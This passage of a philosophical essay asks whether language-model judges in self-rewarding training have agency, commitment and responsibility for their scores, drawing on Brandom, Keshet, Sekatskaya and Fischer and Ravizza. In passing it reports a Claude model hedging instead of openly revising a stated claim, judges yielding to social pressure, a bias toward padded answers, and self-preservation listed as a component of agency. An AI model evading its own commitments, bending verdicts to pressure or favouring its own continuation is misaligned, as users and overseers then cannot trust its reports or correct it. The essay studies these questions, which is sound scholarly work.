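The philosopher Robert Brandom treats giving reasons as a social practice. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can track and challenge. She is entitled to the claim only while she can defend it, and she can lose that entitlement by accepting something incompatible with it. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies this standard to a short conversation with Claude Sonnet from November 2025.

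The model first argued against banning AI companions, partly because they can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then had it reconsider the ban using terms such as "manipulative targeting". It called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, because governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict its claim about comfort and make a ban more defensible, but it discussed the evidence hypothetically and never stated that the claim had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise its view without fully revising its own.

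Muhammad grants that one conversation is weak evidence. The model's caution may also have been sensible, since the only evidence for the studies was a sentence in the prompt. Muhammad also considers the objection that people hedge in the same way, and replies that people take part in a practice where others can remind them of what they said and hold them to a revision. With the model, readers supply most of the continuity.

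By this standard, the original self-rewarding loop does worse than Claude did. It throws away the rationales and nobody challenges them, so there is no commitment to track. A developer could keep the rationales and make the model explain any later score that conflicts with them. That would at least create a record, though Muhammad might say the developer was keeping track on the model's behalf.

### Sampling and choice

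Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models can't make commitments. On this account, moral responsibility requires commitment, which in turn requires thoughts that mean something to the agent and an ability to treat one's actions as one's own. Language models lack both, so they aren't morally responsible for what they produce. Keshet compares their output to a thermometer reading, which is about temperature only because people interpret it that way, so a faulty thermometer is malfunctioning rather than mistaken.

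Keshet adds that random sampling shouldn't be confused with choosing, because randomness produces variety without anyone deciding the result. This seems right about basil answer B, which scored 3, 4 and 3, since the model didn't revise its judgment between evaluations. But sampling explains only the variation around the model's usual score. If adding a section on drainage raised B's average from 3.33 to 4.33, the model's response to the content would have to explain the increase.

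Some philosophers hold that an agent acts freely if its actions come from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but argues that language models don't qualify because statistical correlations govern their behavior and they don't recognize reasons as reasons. A model that generates several lines of reasoning and picks the most common conclusion hasn't weighed them against each other. The inference from correlations is the most disputable step in this argument. As Sekatskaya's point about training objectives implies, learning from correlations doesn't determine what kind of process a network ends up with. A judge that stopped deducting points for factual errors when the standard covered only clarity would be doing more than associating certain words with low scores.

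Keshet could reply that even such a judge needn't understand anything. No experiment on scores could refute that, because experiments show how the scores change, not what they mean to the model. Keshet's conclusion is also about moral responsibility, and people usually mean less than that when they call a ranking the model's own judgment.

### Why weak responsiveness might be enough

Sekatskaya's less demanding account of agency has five parts: self-preservation, the ability to initiate action, psychological continuity over time, responsiveness to reasons and a stable personality. For responsiveness to reasons, she requires only the weak version of Fischer and Ravizza's standard, which an agent can meet by responding to one sufficient reason. She argues that current models already show some responsiveness, because developers ask them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims conflict.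 A person faces the same problem when a friend asks for an opinion on a mediocre novel. No fixed rule settles such cases, so the model has to weigh the considerations each time.

She treats agency as a matter of degree and places current models in the middle of the range. Fully developed digital agents would also need lasting memory and a stable character. On her view, a self-judging model could therefore be a partial agent even if its rationales had no effect on its scores.

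The weak standard is very easy to meet, however, and Fischer and Ravizza reject it. A judge that ignored every error except one, such as advice to water basil with bleach, would meet it. This doesn't refute Sekatskaya, who combines weak responsiveness with four other conditions, but a judge could meet all five and still judge most answers very poorly.

An earlier defense, Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who ties free will to the ability to respond to reasons. Porter gave language models moral dilemmas and predicted that they would show this ability by adjusting their judgments when personal relationships or social pressure were involved. A relationship may be a good reason to decide differently, but pressure usually isn't. Wu's judges changed their verdicts under pressure too, which counts against their responsiveness to reasons.

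### Making a process one's own

Fischer and Ravizza require that the process be the person's own as well as moderately responsive to reasons. People make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to see themselves as the source of what their choices bring about, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them, and base this view of themselves on evidence. Most people reach this view while growing up among others who treat them as responsible. The condition excludes someone who acts on a process that a scientist secretly installed, even if that process responds well to reasons.

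We would learn little from a model's statement that it takes responsibility for its scores, because developers can train a model to say so or to deny it without changing how it scores answers. It is easier to test whether the model's view of itself rests on evidence. An experimenter could show a judge that it gives padded answers an extra 0.8 points, then check whether it describes its scoring differently and whether the bias shrinks. If both happened, this would show that the model can learn about its own process, but not that anyone could fairly blame it for the bias.

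Training also resembles the case the condition is meant to exclude, because the same developers shape how a model judges and how it describes itself. Fischer and Ravizza can say that an installed self-image doesn't rest on evidence in the right way. But a person's upbringing also shapes both character and self-image, so they would need to explain why upbringing can make a process one's own if training can't.

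Sekatskaya instead holds that a change belongs to an agent if it arises from within and fits the agent's stable values and goals, and that a change developers impose without consent is a form of manipulation. The self-rewarding loop has features of both. The model's scores determine which answers it learns from, but researchers wrote the scoring prompt, chose the training formula and decided when to train.

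### A borrowed standard and an averaged score

A model can exercise judgment while applying someone else's standard. A teacher with an official marking scheme still has to decide whether an essay's argument is "well supported". Similarly, the self-rewarding prompt leaves the model to decide whether basil answer B covers the question comprehensively despite omitting drainage. The model is responsible for deciding that B falls short, even though the researchers made comprehensiveness worth a point. If a criterion were only "at most 12 words", the model would have almost nothing to judge. The case that the standard is also the model's own is stronger when the model writes the criteria, as in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*.

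Averaging raises a different problem, because it can produce a score the model never gave. Answer A got 4, 4 and 5, which a script averaged to 4.33. Whether 4.33 is the model's judgment depends partly on what we count as the model. Sekatskaya favors the view that the subject is a single running conversation. In that case, three subjects would have scored A and three others would have scored D, so the ranking would combine scores from separate subjects, none of which scored both answers.

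If the subject is instead the trained network, which stays the same across all the evaluations in a round, the three scores are samples of one disposition. The average estimates the score that the network tends to give:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{S_1 + S_2 + S_3}{3} \approx \mathbb{E}[S \mid x, y]$$

where $x$ is the request and $y$ is the answer. The script then works like a measuring instrument, and it makes sense to say that the model ranks A above D. But no single rationale explains the average, which depends on all the rationales the model might have written.

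Even then, the way the script combines the scores can affect which answer wins. Suppose A had scored 5, 3 and 3, and C had scored 2, 4 and 4. A would have won on average, 3.67 to 3.33. If the script had instead compared the first, second and third scores separately and counted wins, C would have won two to one. The researchers chose to average, and in a case like this their choice would decide which answer the model learns to prefer.
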